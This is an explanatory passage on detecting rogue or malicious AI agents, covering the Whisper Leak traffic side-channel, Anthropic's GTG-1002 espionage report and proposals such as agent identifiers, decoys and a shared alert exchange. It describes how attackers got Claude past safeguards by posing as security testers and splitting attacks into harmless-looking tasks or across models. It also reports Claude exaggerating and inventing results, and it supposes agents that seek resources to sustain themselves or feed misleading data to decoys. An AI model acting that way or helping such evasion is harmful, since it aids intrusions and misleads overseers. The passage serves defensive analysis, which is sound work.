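*Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. The researchers sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

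For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure of how well it catches the target topic without false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations for 17 models with no false alarms.

That projection is weaker than it sounds. If the classifier catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the proportion of its alarms that are real is

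r / (r + 10,000f)

The published figures suggest that each test used about 2,340 unrelated conversations. If none of them caused a false alarm, the projected proportion of alarms that are real is 100%. If just one did, f would be 1/2,340, and with r at 10% only 2.3% of alarms would be real, which is the figure reported for four of the other models. A test of this size can't distinguish an excellent detector from a nearly useless one when targets are so rare, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

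Providers can also hide the pattern by adding random text to each fragment of a streamed reply, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think that drop is probably enough to make the method impractical for now. Sending several fragments together also helps, though the benefit varies by model.

*Whisper Leak* tested whether conversation topics could be identified, and the later *ANT* study tested whether hostile agents could be recognised. If one agent run in a million were hostile, the best-known classifier in the *ANT* study would raise about 12,000 false alarms for each true one, given the error rates measured in that study.

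A simpler clue is which machine contacts an AI model. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the security company Resemble AI, advises companies to look for traffic to model providers from machines with no business reason to contact them. He was describing how to find agents that employees had installed without permission, but the same check could find malware. Google has documented a program called PROMPTFLUX that sent hourly requests to Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code. A company that noticed an old payroll server contacting Gemini every hour would have good reason to investigate. This check works only if the agent's program runs inside the company's network. If it runs on the attacker's own machine, the company's records will include the break-in but not the model calls.

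### GTG-1002, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that attackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the agents carried these out with common open-source tools. Anthropic estimates the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

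Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from sustained activity in its own account records. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

The targets themselves could have recorded much of the attack. Claude probed hundreds of services, tried stolen passwords on many internal systems and, in one database theft, created a new account for later access. Some attacks made the target's machine connect back to the attackers to confirm that a flaw could be exploited. These are familiar signs of an intrusion, but security teams may not have had time to investigate them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which such teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed.

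None of these records would have identified Claude. The attackers ran their tools on separate machines, so the requests to Anthropic didn't come from the targets' networks. Activity peaked at several operations a second. Anthropic takes this as proof that no person was directing every step, but an ordinary scanning program is just as fast.

Some security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont criticised it for giving no technical indicators, such as the attackers' IP addresses, and thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools anyway. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the model than other users did.

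The complaint about indicators is fair, because without them an organisation that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't check whether it had been a target, and outsiders can't verify the attribution to China or the estimate of 80% to 90%. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it used the report to recommend AI for defence. But Anthropic admitted in the report that its safeguards failed at first, and that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. The campaign probably happened much as described, but the degree of autonomy is Anthropic's own estimate.

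### The same attack on private hardware

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no records of the attack. The targets would still have had their logs, and internet providers might have had flow records of connections to the attackers' servers. An investigator might have traced those servers through passive DNS or found one that the attackers had left open. Evidence that an AI system was running the attack would have had to come from one of the attackers' servers, seized or left exposed, from an informant or an intelligence agency, or from a decoy that elicited that evidence.

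Renting the computers would leave some records with a cloud company, including the customer's account and the amount of computing used. A state with its own data centre could avoid leaving those records. If it also attacked through hijacked machines abroad, foreign observers might see only those machines.

Sabin reports that, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, attackers in several cases switched to open models when Claude's safeguards got in their way. Other attackers use several models at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign that used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for harder work, and another, against the Mexican government, that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each provider saw only part of the attackers' activity.

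Splitting a task can also help attackers get past safeguards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between an open model and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately.

### Identifiers, decoys and a shared exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several ways to fill these gaps. One is an agent identifier, a digital credential that an agent would show to every service it contacts. The credential would list who is responsible for the agent, which model it uses and what it may do, and the service would check these details against a registry. If a hospital's agent was allowed only to submit insurance claims but started asking for patients' old records, the insurer could block it, tell the hospital and warn others about that agent.

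Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare supports, already provides a simpler form of identification. A company publishes a cryptographic key, its agents sign their web requests with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. A valid signature proves which company sent the request, but not which of its agents sent it or whether that agent is behaving properly.

Neither system identifies an agent that conceals itself. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents on attackers' own models will mostly have no identifier, and that an agent using an ordinary browser session may look like a person. An attacker might also steal a valid credential. The main benefit is that services could set aside the agents they recognise and examine the remaining traffic more closely. This helps only once a large share of legitimate agents carry identifiers.

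A decoy can detect an agent that doesn't cooperate, but only if the agent visits it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys where an agent trying to sustain itself would look for resources, such as near GPU clusters, stored cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company could also plant files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when anyone opens or moves them. An agent that recognised a decoy could feed it misleading information.

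A common alert format would help companies describe incidents involving agents consistently. The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would then combine reports from model providers, cloud companies and others across national borders. It could have connected the separate parts of an attack that used both Claude and GPT-4.1. Existing bodies such as Shadowserver already share addresses and malware names, but the exchange would focus on information that model and cloud companies hold.

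| Proposal | Against an agent that doesn't cooperate | Who would control the data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Weak; a missing identifier is only a reason to look more closely | Whoever runs the registry: AI platforms, a consortium, a sector body or a government |
| Web Bot Auth | Weak, for the same reason | Each website, and any company that checks signatures for it |
| Decoys | Useful if the agent visits and doesn't recognise them | The decoy's operator |
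| Common alert format | Useful only after somebody has detected the agent | The companies that send and receive alerts |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Useful if its members hold some of the evidence | The exchange and its members; Mittelsteadt and colleagues want industry to lead it |

The exchange looks most promising for attacks that use commercial models or rented computers. For an attack run on private hardware, the exchange would depend on reports from targets and on what cloud and network companies had noticed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest studying a network of sensors modelled on CRISP, a US programme that monitors traffic at electricity companies. Such sensors could record an uncooperative agent's traffic, but they would also collect data about everyone else on those networks.

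It makes sense for AI and cloud companies to lead the exchange because they have most of the relevant records, but they have a conflict of interest when the suspicious agent belongs to a member. Someone at OpenAI had apparently seen the posts on DSEWiki long before the public heard of them, and a voluntary exchange might not have shortened that delay. The exchange's rules would need to require members to report their own agents and to let an independent body check the records when a member says nothing serious has happened.
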